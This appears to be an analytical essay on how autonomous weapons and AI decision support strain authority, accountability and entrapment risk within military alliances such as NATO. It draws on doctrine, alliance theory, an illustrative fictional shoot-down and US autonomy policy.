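# When one ally's military AI acts without clear authority: coordination failure and accountability in alliances

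## How allied forces authorise a strike, and where AI enters

A military alliance is a group of states that have agreed to defend one another. Its members often fight under one commander, but each government keeps its own law, its own policy on the use of force and its own say over who may approve an attack. Members now also differ over how much of the work involved in an attack a machine may do. Artificial intelligence (AI) is used for this work in two forms. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a human to decide on.

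If one ally's missile battery shoots down the wrong aircraft and a new country enters the war as a result, every ally faces that wider war, whether or not its government agreed to the shot. The shot is therefore a strategic decision, even if a junior operator or a machine made it. It is also an unaccountable decision if nobody can identify a person or state that authorised it, or hold one responsible. No publicly confirmed case fully matches this description, but the published procedures of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) show where one could arise, because they set out who approves what.

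### What governments hand over

NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's capstone doctrine, distinguishes several degrees of authority over troops. Full command covers every aspect of operations and administration and exists only within a national service, so no NATO commander holds it over another country's forces. When a government contributes a unit, a transfer of authority normally gives the NATO commander one of two lesser powers. Operational command lets the commander assign missions, deploy units and reassign forces. Under operational control, which is narrower, the commander may direct the unit on specific missions, usually within limits of function, time or place, but may not use its parts separately.

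Suppose a government places an air defence battalion under NATO operational control to guard an airbase. The NATO commander can order the battalion to guard the base, but cannot detach one launcher and send it elsewhere. The home government still administers and supplies the battalion, which also keeps a national superior. Britain, for example, normally appoints a national contingent commander when its forces join a coalition, and keeps staff in NATO headquarters so that London retains oversight.

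Responsibility follows the same chain. Under NATO's rule, a commander who delegates authority keeps overall responsibility for the command, while the subordinate answers to the commander for carrying out the task. The rule traces authority from one officer to the next, and an autonomous weapon is equipment at the end of that chain, so responsibility ought to rest with whoever set it to work. It is easy to identify who that was when one crew owns the radar, the software and the missile, but much harder when officers of several nations have each set up a part.

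### Rules of engagement, caveats and red cards

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where and how force may be used. The North Atlantic Council, on which all member governments sit, approves them for NATO operations. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) adds two limits, the law of armed conflict and the domestic law of each participating nation. Targeting guidance may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but not looser.

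The targeting procedures do not restrict self-defence, and each person's right to it depends on national law and policy. Allies broadly accept that it covers imminent as well as actual attacks, but they can differ over whether an approaching object poses an imminent threat. One ally may therefore think it needs authorisation to strike an object that another believes it can strike without any. The relation between self-defence and the law of armed conflict is also contested. Belgium recorded a reservation to the doctrine because a diagram seemed to suggest that this law stops applying where self-defence begins.

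A national caveat, long used in allied operations, is a restriction that a government places on what its forces may do under a coalition commander. A red card is the power of a national representative in a coalition headquarters to refuse a task or target for that nation's forces. The 2021 doctrine no longer refers to a "Red Card Holder", but it describes an official with much the same function, the national approval authority. This official is based at NATO's strategic headquarters or with the task force, and decides on the nation's behalf with advice from national lawyers and policy staff. The official refers targets beyond their delegated limit to the national capital.

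A red card lets a state withhold its own forces from a strike, but does not stop another ally from striking with its own. A state can also use the card only when it receives a request it can refuse. A state that streams radar data to its allies around the clock receives no such request when another ally's launcher uses a track from that stream.

The allies also interpret the common doctrine differently. The United States attached ten reservations to it. In one, it rejects the presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. Two officers from different countries can therefore have the same evidence about a building whose use is in doubt and start from different presumptions.

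### A deliberate strike, phase by phase

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know exist. It is the slow and well-documented form of the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. In a coalition, different states may be responsible for different steps. NATO divides deliberate targeting into six phases.

Software can enter at almost any of these steps. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews decision support tools that companies and governments had proposed or were already marketing. Their uses include mapping enemy forces, selecting artillery targets, pairing weapons with targets, generating courses of action and forecasting whether they will succeed. The review excludes software that physically controls a weapon, such as missile terminal guidance, because no person uses its output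 to make a decision. The table shows where either kind of software could replace the human steps or speed them up.

| Phase | What people do | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent and guidance | The Council approves broad sets of targets; the commander turns political direction into targeting guidance | Decision support can generate and compare courses of action |
| 2. Target development | Analysts identify and describe each target; a board under the commander checks it against orders and law | Decision support can find candidates and determine which ones analysts see first |
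| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians | Decision support can propose the pairing and speed up the estimate |
| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves a prioritised list, which is a formal order to engage | Decision support can rank the list and shorten the time for review |
| 5. Planning and execution | Component commands task their units, and crews carry out the strike | An autonomous weapon can select and engage the target in the crew's place |
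| 6. Assessment | Staff judge the effect and recommend whether to strike again | Decision support can assess damage and propose a second strike |

To approve an engagement, a commander needs target engagement authority, which can be delegated only if the operation plan allows it. The Council sets the level of civilian harm that a commander may accept, and a target that exceeds a commander's limit is referred to someone with a higher one. Some sensitive targets need approval from the Supreme Allied Commander Europe or the Council. Individual nations can also run their own reviews. The doctrine calls for formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them, especially in phases 2 and 4. After a deliberate strike, investigators should therefore find several named people who approved it.

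It is less clear whether those people could have said no. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks describes how the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the company Palantir that ran Anthropic's Claude model, helped to generate and prioritise targets in that year's war between the United States and Iran. It puts the tempo at a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is a day divided by a thousand. Reviewers may have had longer, because staffs work in parallel and may have prepared many targets beforehand. Ten teams dividing the targets and working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each one, which is still little time to question a recommendation built from sources that the reviewer has not seen.

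Apart from the pressure of speed, the same commentary warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options reach the commander. The officer in phase 4 may carefully weigh every target on the list and never learn what the ranking left out in phase 2.

NATO lacks some of the tools for phase 3 and relies on its members for weapon matching, precise coordinates and estimates of civilian harm. One ally's software may therefore produce the estimate that another ally's officer relies on to approve a strike. The NATO doctrine treats the estimate as an aid that does not replace the commander's judgement. This rule is sound, but an officer without access to the underlying weapons data will find it hard to follow. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* also notes that sharing data between partners' systems is hard and that NATO has no mechanism to enforce standards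 for AI.

### An air defence engagement

The six phases can take days or longer. For targets found during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours, NATO uses dynamic targeting, which does the same work faster. A third category, "combat engagement", covers cases too immediate for either method but outside self-defence. Air defences often have less than a minute to respond to an incoming object. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, for example, covers ten kilometres in 40 seconds.

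Most human authorisation therefore comes before any threat appears. NATO's *AJP-3.3*, its doctrine for air and space operations, describes orders that assign missile units an area or asset to defend and control their posture. A separate order governs the data links between units. The air and missile defence commander coordinates all this activity "regardless of system ownership", so that one country's radar can serve another's launcher.

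Once an object appears, the engagement runs roughly as follows.

1. A radar detects the object, and software joins successive detections into a track, a running record of its position, speed and heading.
2. Operators or software identify it. They can use an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, the object's own radio emissions, or its radar signature. An AI classifier can combine such clues into a label with a confidence score.
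3. Someone, or something, assesses the danger: what the object could hit, and how soon.
4. The system proposes a launcher. An operator approves the shot, or the system fires by itself because the track meets conditions that people set earlier.
5. The crew checks the result and, if time allows, fires again.

Decision support can speed up the second and third steps, while an autonomous weapon removes human approval from the fourth. Automated air defences have long engaged targets without human intervention, within narrow preset limits. Newer systems differ mainly in how they identify targets. An officer can read a rule about speed, altitude and heading and judge whether it suits the airspace over a particular coast. A classifier's score is harder to judge because its meaning depends on the data the software learned from. Probasco and colleagues warn that such systems tend to fail in settings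 that differ meaningfully from their training.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human involvement is usually described in terms of a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot engage a target until a person approves that specific engagement. With a human on the loop, the system engages on its own unless a human supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, people still choose when and where to activate the system, but nobody can intervene once it is active.

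These labels describe a system's design, and they can be wrong in practice if the supervisor has too little time to act. If a supervisor needs half a minute to make sense of a track and the weapon fires after ten seconds, the supervisor is nominally on the loop but effectively out of it. An override protocol sets out who may stop or take over a system, by what means and within what time. It works only if it gives that person enough time to understand the situation and act. In a coalition, the labels can also differ by state. One ally's officer may have a stop button while the ally whose radar feeds the weapon has none.

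A decision that involves AI can lack an owner because nobody approved it, because someone approved it only in name, or because several states each approved part of it.

If an engagement fell outside every order, nobody approved it. A fault may have caused it, or the weapon may have met a situation that its users never considered. The boundary between approved and unapproved engagements is blurred. For example, officers may permit automatic fire at missiles within a certain area, but it is doubtful that they have thereby approved destroying an airliner that strays into it.

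Approval is nominal when an officer approves a strike without the time or information to do anything else, or trusts the machine so much that they no longer consider refusing. Because the record still names the officer, the case can look better documented than it is, and an inquiry that looks no further than the name may blame the person who had the least control over the outcome.

When approval is split among several states, each may follow its own rules and keep full records without anyone having approved the strike as a whole. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, calls this escalation through diffusion, in which an action allowed under one member's permissive threshold commits members who never authorised it.

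These problems need different remedies. Tighter operating limits help prevent engagements that nobody approved, but they do little about an officer who approves every strike. Giving that officer more time for review helps, but it doesn't settle whose approval counts when three governments are involved.

### The three-state case

The following example adapts a scenario from Oktenli in which three allies with different rules share one kill chain. The states, numbers and outcome are fictional.

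State A's radar tracks inbound objects, and A requires a human to approve each engagement, which takes 40 seconds. State B owns the launcher and allows autonomous engagement in a pre-approved area when the classifier's confidence is at least 0.90. State C commands the network and treats inbound objects as a matter of self-defence. The classifier scores one object at 0.94 with 25 seconds left to engage it, too few for A's approval process. The system fires, and the object turns out to be a crewed aircraft from a country not yet in the war.

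Each of the three states had a deployment threshold, a set of conditions for letting the system engage, and the thresholds led to different results. A's procedure took 15 seconds longer than the time available, so A's rule did not allow a shot, whatever an operator thought of the track. B's condition was met by a margin of 0.04. C saw an inbound object and, on its reading of self-defence, needed no specific authorisation.

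Even if the classifier is well calibrated, about six in every hundred tracks that score 0.94 carry the wrong label. That rate holds only for objects and conditions like those in its test data, which may not include a neutral power's aircraft near a war zone. B's officers accepted some rate of error when they set the threshold at 0.90, but the number alone does not show whether they were considering the risk of wasting a missile or of making a new enemy.

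Nobody approved this specific engagement. B had approved a class of engagements in advance, C had configured the network that made them possible, and A had supplied the data needed to form the track. Oktenli names the corresponding candidates for responsibility: the state whose platform fired, the commander whose configuration set the threshold, and the state whose sensors cued the platform. He argues that none of them is designated in advance as responsible.

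Oktenli argues that machine speed leaves no room for a coalition commander's decision, and cites NATO's phased targeting cycle as the deliberate tempo that autonomy is meant to outrun. The comparison is not quite fair, because air defence shots in self-defence never went through the six phases, with or without AI. People have long delegated the authority for such shots in advance, through orders and rules of engagement. Under NATO's command doctrine, whoever delegated the authority to fire keeps responsibility for it. That only partly settles who is responsible in the three-state case, because the rule points both to C's commander, who ran the network, and to B's government, which kept full command of the launcher and wrote the condition under which it fired. The rule hardly applies to A, which delegated no authority to fire and whose own procedure the shot bypassed.

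The evidence would also be scattered. A deliberate strike leaves a record of the validation board's decisions and an approved target list. Here, investigators would depend on logs held by three governments, and they could tell whose threshold the system applied only if someone had recorded it.

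## What alliance theory predicts

After B's launcher shoots down the neutral aircraft, State A must decide whether to support its allies in a confrontation that its own rules would have kept it out of. Scholars of alliances described this kind of problem decades before missile batteries used AI classifiers. Their theory explains much of the three-state case, but it is less able to explain a shot that no government decided to take.

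### Abandonment and entrapment

The standard account is in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. It uses two terms, abandonment and entrapment, that Snyder credited to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment means that an ally leaves the alliance or withholds its support. Entrapment means that a state is drawn into a conflict over an ally's interests that it shares only partly or not at all.

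Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that a government that supports its ally makes abandonment less likely but may encourage the ally to take more risks, while one that holds its ally back may lead the ally to doubt the alliance and leave. Snyder writes that a government restrains an ally by threatening not to fight for it. Most governments would like both to restrain their ally and to deter the enemy, but a vague commitment makes the threat to the ally more credible, while a firm one does more to deter the enemy.

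The stronger partner usually worries more about entrapment and the weaker one about abandonment. Peh and colleagues argue that a weaker ally can fear both at once, because it has little control over its partner but still suffers the consequences of its partner's actions. Japan was in this position in the late 1950s. It hosted American bases and feared being drawn into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, but its security treaty gave it no way to influence American behaviour.

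Weaker allies have some ways to restrain a stronger one. They can consult it, rally other countries or approach the adversary directly. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed Washington to make the Chinese Nationalists withdraw from disputed offshore islands. Such pressure takes time, and it works only if the stronger ally's government has not yet made up its mind.

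### Entrapment that no government chose

In the usual account of entrapment, every step is a decision. A government takes a risk it would otherwise avoid because it expects its ally's help. The adversary responds, and the ally must fight or desert its partner. Snyder treats states as rational actors and deliberately leaves their internal politics out of the model, so the model does not cover an act that no government chose.

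With an autonomous weapon system on a shared network, the sequence could run as follows.

1. Well before a crisis, one member sets a deployment threshold and connects its launcher to the network.
2. During the crisis, an object meets the conditions and the system fires before anyone can consult.
3. The country that has lost an aircraft holds the alliance responsible. It cannot see whose threshold applied, and it may retaliate against whichever member it can reach.
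4. The other members must join the fight or stand aside.

People still make the final decision, but in worse circumstances. State A could announce that its own rule did not allow the shot, but State B might see this as abandonment, and the aircraft's home country might not believe A, since A's radar supplied the track.

Snyder's method of restraint, threatening to withhold support, can influence B's government at the first step, when officials choose the threshold, but it has no effect on the classifier at the second. The older theory applies well to the first step. A government that expects its allies to share the consequences of a mistaken shot has less reason to be cautious, so an alliance guarantee could encourage a loose threshold just as it can encourage a reckless foreign policy. The theory cannot explain an engagement that the people who set the threshold never foresaw.

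### Lin-Greenberg's argument

The Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that military AI could damage the sense of equality and shared decision-making among allies. Countries that fight together want a say in how they fight, and they would lose it if machines did the fighting. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, developed this concern, arguing that AI makes it even harder for allied forces to work together and for allied governments to agree. He expects the effects to be worse in ad hoc coalitions than in formal alliances such as NATO.

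Lin-Greenberg's argument begins with unequal capability. Some allies will have military AI and others will not, because they lack the money, skills or public support. During the Kosovo air campaign of 1999, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons or too little training to use them, so a few countries conducted most of the campaign. This caused resentment, and he expects AI to do the same. He also cites a survey in which 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, against 52% of Americans. Both countries host American troops, and either might object to an ally using such weapons from its territory. Unequal capability also affects accountability, because the members that supply most of the AI will in practice set most of the thresholds.

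Even well-equipped allies have trouble sharing data. A classifier that recognises missile sites needs many images of them for training and a continuing supply of new ones. Governments usually share finished intelligence reports, which conceal how they obtained the information, but raw images and signals can expose the strengths and weaknesses of the sensors that collected them. Governments also fear that a partner will use the data for its own purposes. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of Turkey, which may have used intelligence shared for operations against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. Incompatible formats and separate classified networks add to the difficulty.

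Sharing data also creates a danger, because one state's flawed data can affect operations across the alliance. An enemy that wants to corrupt the data will probably look for the member with the weakest safeguards. Allies that share freely may therefore all make the same mistake, though sharing too little may leave them with classifiers that were never trained on certain objects.

AI also gives allies less time to consult. In an American exercise that Lin-Greenberg describes, a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically sent another platform to look more closely, and software then chose a weapon and passed the target to a destroyer. Allied governments could face similar time pressure if their systems detected a rival's mobile missile launchers leaving their garrisons. The governments might disagree about what to do, and the launchers would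 become harder to find while they argued. A country acting alone would face the same time limit but would not have to persuade any partners.

Allies may also differ in how far they trust AI. Many AI systems cannot explain how they reached a conclusion, and people in some countries are more willing than others to accept one. In a 2018 survey, 13% of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States, 21% in Canada and 43% in Turkey. The survey is several years old and covered the general public, so it is weak evidence of how trained officers would behave. Lin-Greenberg also cites a more relevant case, that of the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, who said publicly that he was not yet willing to rely on AI to analyse drone video. If one ally's commander acts on a recommendation that another refuses to accept, they may disagree about whether a threat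 exists.

The last step is deception by an adversary, who could use deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic recordings, to give troops false orders in a commander's voice. Multinational forces may be especially easy to fool because their staff do not always know one another's procedures. Fabricated recordings of political leaders could also make allies fear abandonment. Voice imitation has already worked outside the military. In 2019, criminals imitated an energy executive's voice and persuaded an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

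These difficulties reinforce one another. An officer who distrusts an ally's classifier will want to see the data behind it, but the ally may be unwilling to share that data, and there may be no time to ask. Lin-Greenberg mostly predicts, however, that allies will hesitate or fail to act together, which is closer to abandonment than to entrapment. The risk of entrapment comes mainly from his proposed remedy for lack of time, which is to give commanders authority in advance. He acknowledges that junior commanders given this authority may use force in ways that allied governments do not want.

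He presents the argument as a framework for later research and does not test it. The argument gives good reasons to expect friction, but he does not estimate how often friction would lead to a split.

### Standardised machines, separate authority

Oktenli worries that NATO has standardised its machines so that they work together well, but has not standardised the authority under which they act. The alliance has an Autonomy Implementation Plan, six principles for the responsible use of AI, and regular exercises in which members practise operating their systems together. The principles require systems to be accountable, governable and traceable, but they do not determine whose threshold prevails when two members' systems act together in the same second.

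On such a network, the permissive member has an advantage because its permission may be enough for a launcher to fire, while another state's caution matters only if that state can stop the shot. This asymmetry makes escalation through diffusion possible. Oktenli distinguishes this kind of escalation from the kind between enemies, in which one side mistakes the other's automated response for an attack. Allies, by contrast, may understand each other fully and still not have agreed on a decision.

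Oktenli's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026) applies the same reasoning to American promises to defend allies. Oktenli uses "entrapment at machine speed" to describe a case in which an ally's system fires and the United States inherits a decision to escalate that it never made. In December 2024, the United States and Japan issued guidelines for consulting on the gravest decisions their alliance could face, but such procedures depend on ministers and commanders having time to talk. An adversary could also exploit differences between allies by staging provocations that one member's systems would answer and another's would ignore, then learn each country's rules from the responses.

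Oktenli's evidence for the trend comes from exercises by Australia, Britain and the United States, which cooperate on defence technology under the AUKUS pact. In February 2026 more than 200 of their personnel tested about thirty autonomous capabilities, and in earlier rounds the three navies showed they could control one another's autonomous craft. Shared control makes a clash of national rules possible, but these exercises do not show that one occurred, and Oktenli writes that the problem is "not yet a live crisis".

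A cautious state could keep its veto in an interoperable network. The network could be designed so that a launcher could not fire until the country whose radar supplied the track consented. But waiting for consent would use up some of the seconds available for the engagement, and an ally under attack might reasonably refuse the delay.

### Two illustrative calculations

The first calculation shows how the risk of an unauthorised strategic act grows with the size of an alliance. Suppose that each of *n* members has the same probability *p* of committing such an act during a crisis, and that the members' risks are independent. The probability that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one such act is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, that chance is about 10% for five members and 48% for 32, the number in NATO.

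The 2% is invented, and the independence assumption is doubtful because allies may buy software from the same supplier, rely on the same data and face the same provocation. With each member's risk still at 2%, the chance of at least one failure could range from 2%, if all 32 would fail in exactly the same circumstances, to 64%, if no two failures ever coincide. In the first case, any failure would involve every member at once.

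Members would also differ in *p*, and many might have no autonomous weapons near the crisis. If four members each had a 2% risk and the other 28 had none, the combined risk would be about 8%.

The formula applies equally to unauthorised acts by people, such as a frightened pilot or a reckless general. If the risk from people alone were 1% per member, a 32-member alliance would have a 28% chance of an unauthorised act. AI would account for the rise to 48% only if it doubled each member's risk. It could also lower that risk by preventing human mistakes. The formula also leaves out part of Oktenli's problem. In the three-state case, B's rules allowed the shot, so an alliance could eliminate every act that its members regard as unauthorised and still face a dispute of this kind.

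The second calculation concerns the threshold. If a well-calibrated classifier labels 40 tracks as threats, each with a confidence of 0.95, then on average 38 are real threats and two are not.

| Confidence threshold | Tracks engaged | Expected wrong engagements | Real threats left to other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

The stricter threshold prevents both expected mistakes, but only by leaving the real threats to someone else. If a single officer following State A's procedure spent 40 seconds on each track, all 40 would take almost 27 minutes. The lower threshold carries a substantial political risk because, if the errors are independent, the chance of engaging all 40 tracks without a mistake is only about 13%.

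A threshold also implies a judgement about how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let *E* be the harm from engaging the wrong object and *M* the harm from letting a real threat through. If every shot hits and no other defence is available, firing at confidence *c* is worthwhile when *c* × *M* is greater than (1 − *c*) × *E*. A threshold of 0.90 therefore makes sense if a wrong engagement is nine times as bad as a missed threat, and a threshold of 0.99 makes sense if it is 99 times as bad.

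Allies can disagree about that ratio without either being careless. A country beneath the missiles' flight path will give great weight to the 38 threats, while a distant ally may care more about the two mistakes, especially if one could bring a new country into the war. The distant ally may fear that a threshold of 0.90 could entrap it, and the exposed ally may see 0.99 as abandonment. Oktenli's proposal to use the strictest declared threshold by default would settle which number the system applies, but it would also resolve the political disagreement in the distant ally's favour.

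### The sceptical case

Sceptics of entanglement have good historical evidence to start from. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the empirical research in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* and found that scholars had not identified any case in which the United States fought for a partner that had risked war because an American commitment emboldened it. Beckley, in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, concludes that alliance commitments have drawn the United States into far fewer conflicts than many observers assume.

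Priebe and colleagues did find a weaker effect, which they call entanglement. The United States sometimes fought partly to protect its reputation for keeping commitments, or because it had adopted an ally's interests as its own. These motives helped draw it into the Korean, Vietnam and Libyan wars, and into two Taiwan Strait crises that never became wars. But it also limited its exposure by attaching conditions to its commitments, and it used military and economic aid, with mixed success, to restrain its partners.

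If governments can avoid being dragged into war by allies that act deliberately, they should often be able to cope with a misfire that the ally regrets. A government can apologise for a machine's mistake, pay compensation and switch the system off, but it is much harder to disown a decision made by its own ministers. The adversary may not believe that the machine was at fault, and Lin-Greenberg asks how states should respond when a rival blames an attack on a flawed algorithm.

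Political disagreements can also split an alliance without AI. NATO's members clashed over the Suez crisis in 1956 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Both disputes arose because governments wanted different things, so slower machines would not have resolved them.

NATO has also faced shortages of time before. Before 1978, its analysts thought that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which left allied leaders a week to choose a response. As the Pact expanded its forces, analysts cut these estimates to 14 days of preparation and four days for a decision. NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improved its communications and held more exercises. When it later developed a defence against ballistic missiles, it considered authorising lower-level commanders to fire under specific rules, because an interception would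 leave no time for political consultation. On this view, an autonomous launcher is another system whose rules governments must decide in advance.

Several recent assessments support parts of this position. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, finds that military AI creates no fundamentally new vulnerabilities, although it leaves more room for error and miscalculation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always depend on political decisions. That argument is less reassuring about conventional air defence, where one missile can create a crisis long before anyone considers a nuclear weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists machine miscalculation, accidents, speed and the loss of human barriers to escalation among the risks, but notes that the relationship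 between AI and stability may change as people gain experience with it.

The sceptical case has two weaknesses. First, its evidence on entrapment comes mostly from the United States, which, as the stronger ally, can refuse its allies more easily than they can refuse it. Second, advance delegation works best when everyone accepts the same rules. NATO's earlier reforms dealt with commanders who had too little time, whereas in the three-state case the governments also authorised different things.

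Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how smaller wars might lead to war between great powers. They argue that AI increases the pressure to escalate and weakens the safeguards that used to contain it, though it opens no new route to such a war. During the Cold War, these safeguards included direct communication, decision times measured in hours, and enough distance between great powers and their local partners for the great powers to restrain them.

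Kempkey and colleagues' model multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers become involved, the chance that their involvement leads to escalation, and the chance that de-escalation fails. They do not quantify AI's effect, but because these factors are multiplied, a modest change in one could be serious. If the success rate of de-escalation fell from 95% to 90%, the chance of failure would rise from 5% to 10%. With everything else unchanged, the overall risk would double. The model also allows for AI to reduce the risk by improving crisis management.

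The sceptics are probably right that AI gives allies no new reason to quarrel. The narrower case for a distinct problem is that systems can act under several countries' incompatible permissions before any of them can object. If allies connect their systems without first learning one another's thresholds and negotiating the differences, they may discover a disagreement only after a system has fired. Doing this in advance makes the problem an ordinary, if difficult, part of alliance politics.

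### Evidence that would favour either side

A well-documented incident could support the claim that military AI creates a distinct problem. Investigators would need to find that a system fired within one member's limits but against another participant's rules, and that no state accepted having authorised the shot. They would also need good reason to think that a human crew would have had a real chance to refuse. Even a bitter dispute over an AI error would not be enough if everyone knew who had approved the engagement.

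Sceptics would have a stronger case if allies with different thresholds operated shared autonomous defences through several crises, having found the conflicts between their rules beforehand and set limits to resolve them. Their case would also be stronger if machines made no more errors than people do, and if allies and adversaries treated both kinds of error in much the same way.

Exercises could help separate the possible causes. One coalition staff could have 25 seconds to respond, conflicting national rules and a human operator at the launcher. Another could have the same time limit and rules but an autonomous launcher. If both ended up in the same dispute about who authorised the shot, the cause would be speed and conflicting rules rather than the AI. If the dispute arose mainly with the autonomous launcher, or if its errors were harder to trace, the case that AI creates a distinct problem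 would be stronger.

The absence of an incident would be only weak evidence of safety for some time. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, five members that each carry a 2% risk per crisis would have about a 60% chance of getting through five crises without an unauthorised strategic act.

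## What national rules require, compared

The published policies of real allies conflict less sharply than the rules in the three-state case. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia all insist on some human role in the use of force, but their main public texts contain no general rule that a person must approve each shot by an air defence battery. The six countries differ more over who must approve a weapon before troops receive it, which weapons are exempt from that approval, and whether anyone must be able to intervene once a system is active.

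### The American directive

The most detailed public text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the reissue that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in Pentagon policy. People often cite the directive as if it contained such a rule, and an article in War on the Rocks says they misread the version now in force in the same way.

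The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires two rounds of senior review for some autonomous weapons, in addition to the checks that every weapon undergoes.

1. The service that wants the weapon works out whether it needs senior approval. A working group advises on this, with members from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported.
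2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the proposal with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
3. Before fielding, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
4. The commander who receives the weapon uses it under the rules of engagement for the operation.

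Many air defences can skip the second and third steps. Breaking Defense (2023) describes an exemption for systems that engage equipment rather than people under an operator's supervision. The exemption covers the defence of crewed bases and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, and the operator must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. B's launcher might well qualify if it guarded a base and an operator was supervising it. The exemption depends on what a system is designed to hit, and the launcher would have been built to hit missiles and drones, even though it hit a crewed aircraft. The directive also does not cover cyber weapons.

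The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that "urgent military need" is enough to justify a waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or any that did may have received a waiver. The difference matters to allies, because waivers would suggest that the review is seldom carried out rather than that the Pentagon has shown restraint. The statement predates the 2023 version of the rules, so it is not evidence of how the Pentagon applies them today.

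The directive contains little about individual shots. Designers must build a system to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and to break off or request operator input if it cannot. This safeguard probably would not have been triggered in the three-state case, because the launcher fired inside the approved area and above the approved confidence level. By its software's criteria, the shot matched what its users intended.

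### A directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. The 2023 text was therefore still current then, but allies could no longer assume that it would last.

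The memorandum gives little indication of what the new directive will require of operators. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. An officer who switches off a launcher after a mistaken shot has taken corrective action, so the definition does not necessarily require a chance to stop the shot itself. The memorandum also makes commanders at every level accountable, but the related obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It doesn't address who is accountable for striking a neutral country's aircraft.

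A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a rapid update to the directive could endanger American troops, allies and partners. Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Allies have no formal part in writing the directive, though their forces may have to operate beside the weapons it allows.

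The United States has also revised its targeting doctrine. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the revision was approved in April 2026 and never released. The revised doctrine contrasts present practice, in which a human initiates an action, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

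Both descriptions could be accurate, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present. But the official's assurance goes further than the directive. If the United States later fielded a weapon that fired without approval of each target, it would contradict the official's statement to the press but might not violate the directive.

Congress may impose firmer rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military autonomy into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that covered systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour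 and near misses. The draft would forbid autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Those records would help an investigator of the three-state case more than anything in the current directive. But a committee draft is not law, and the office that would have to test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The draft also endorses lethal autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

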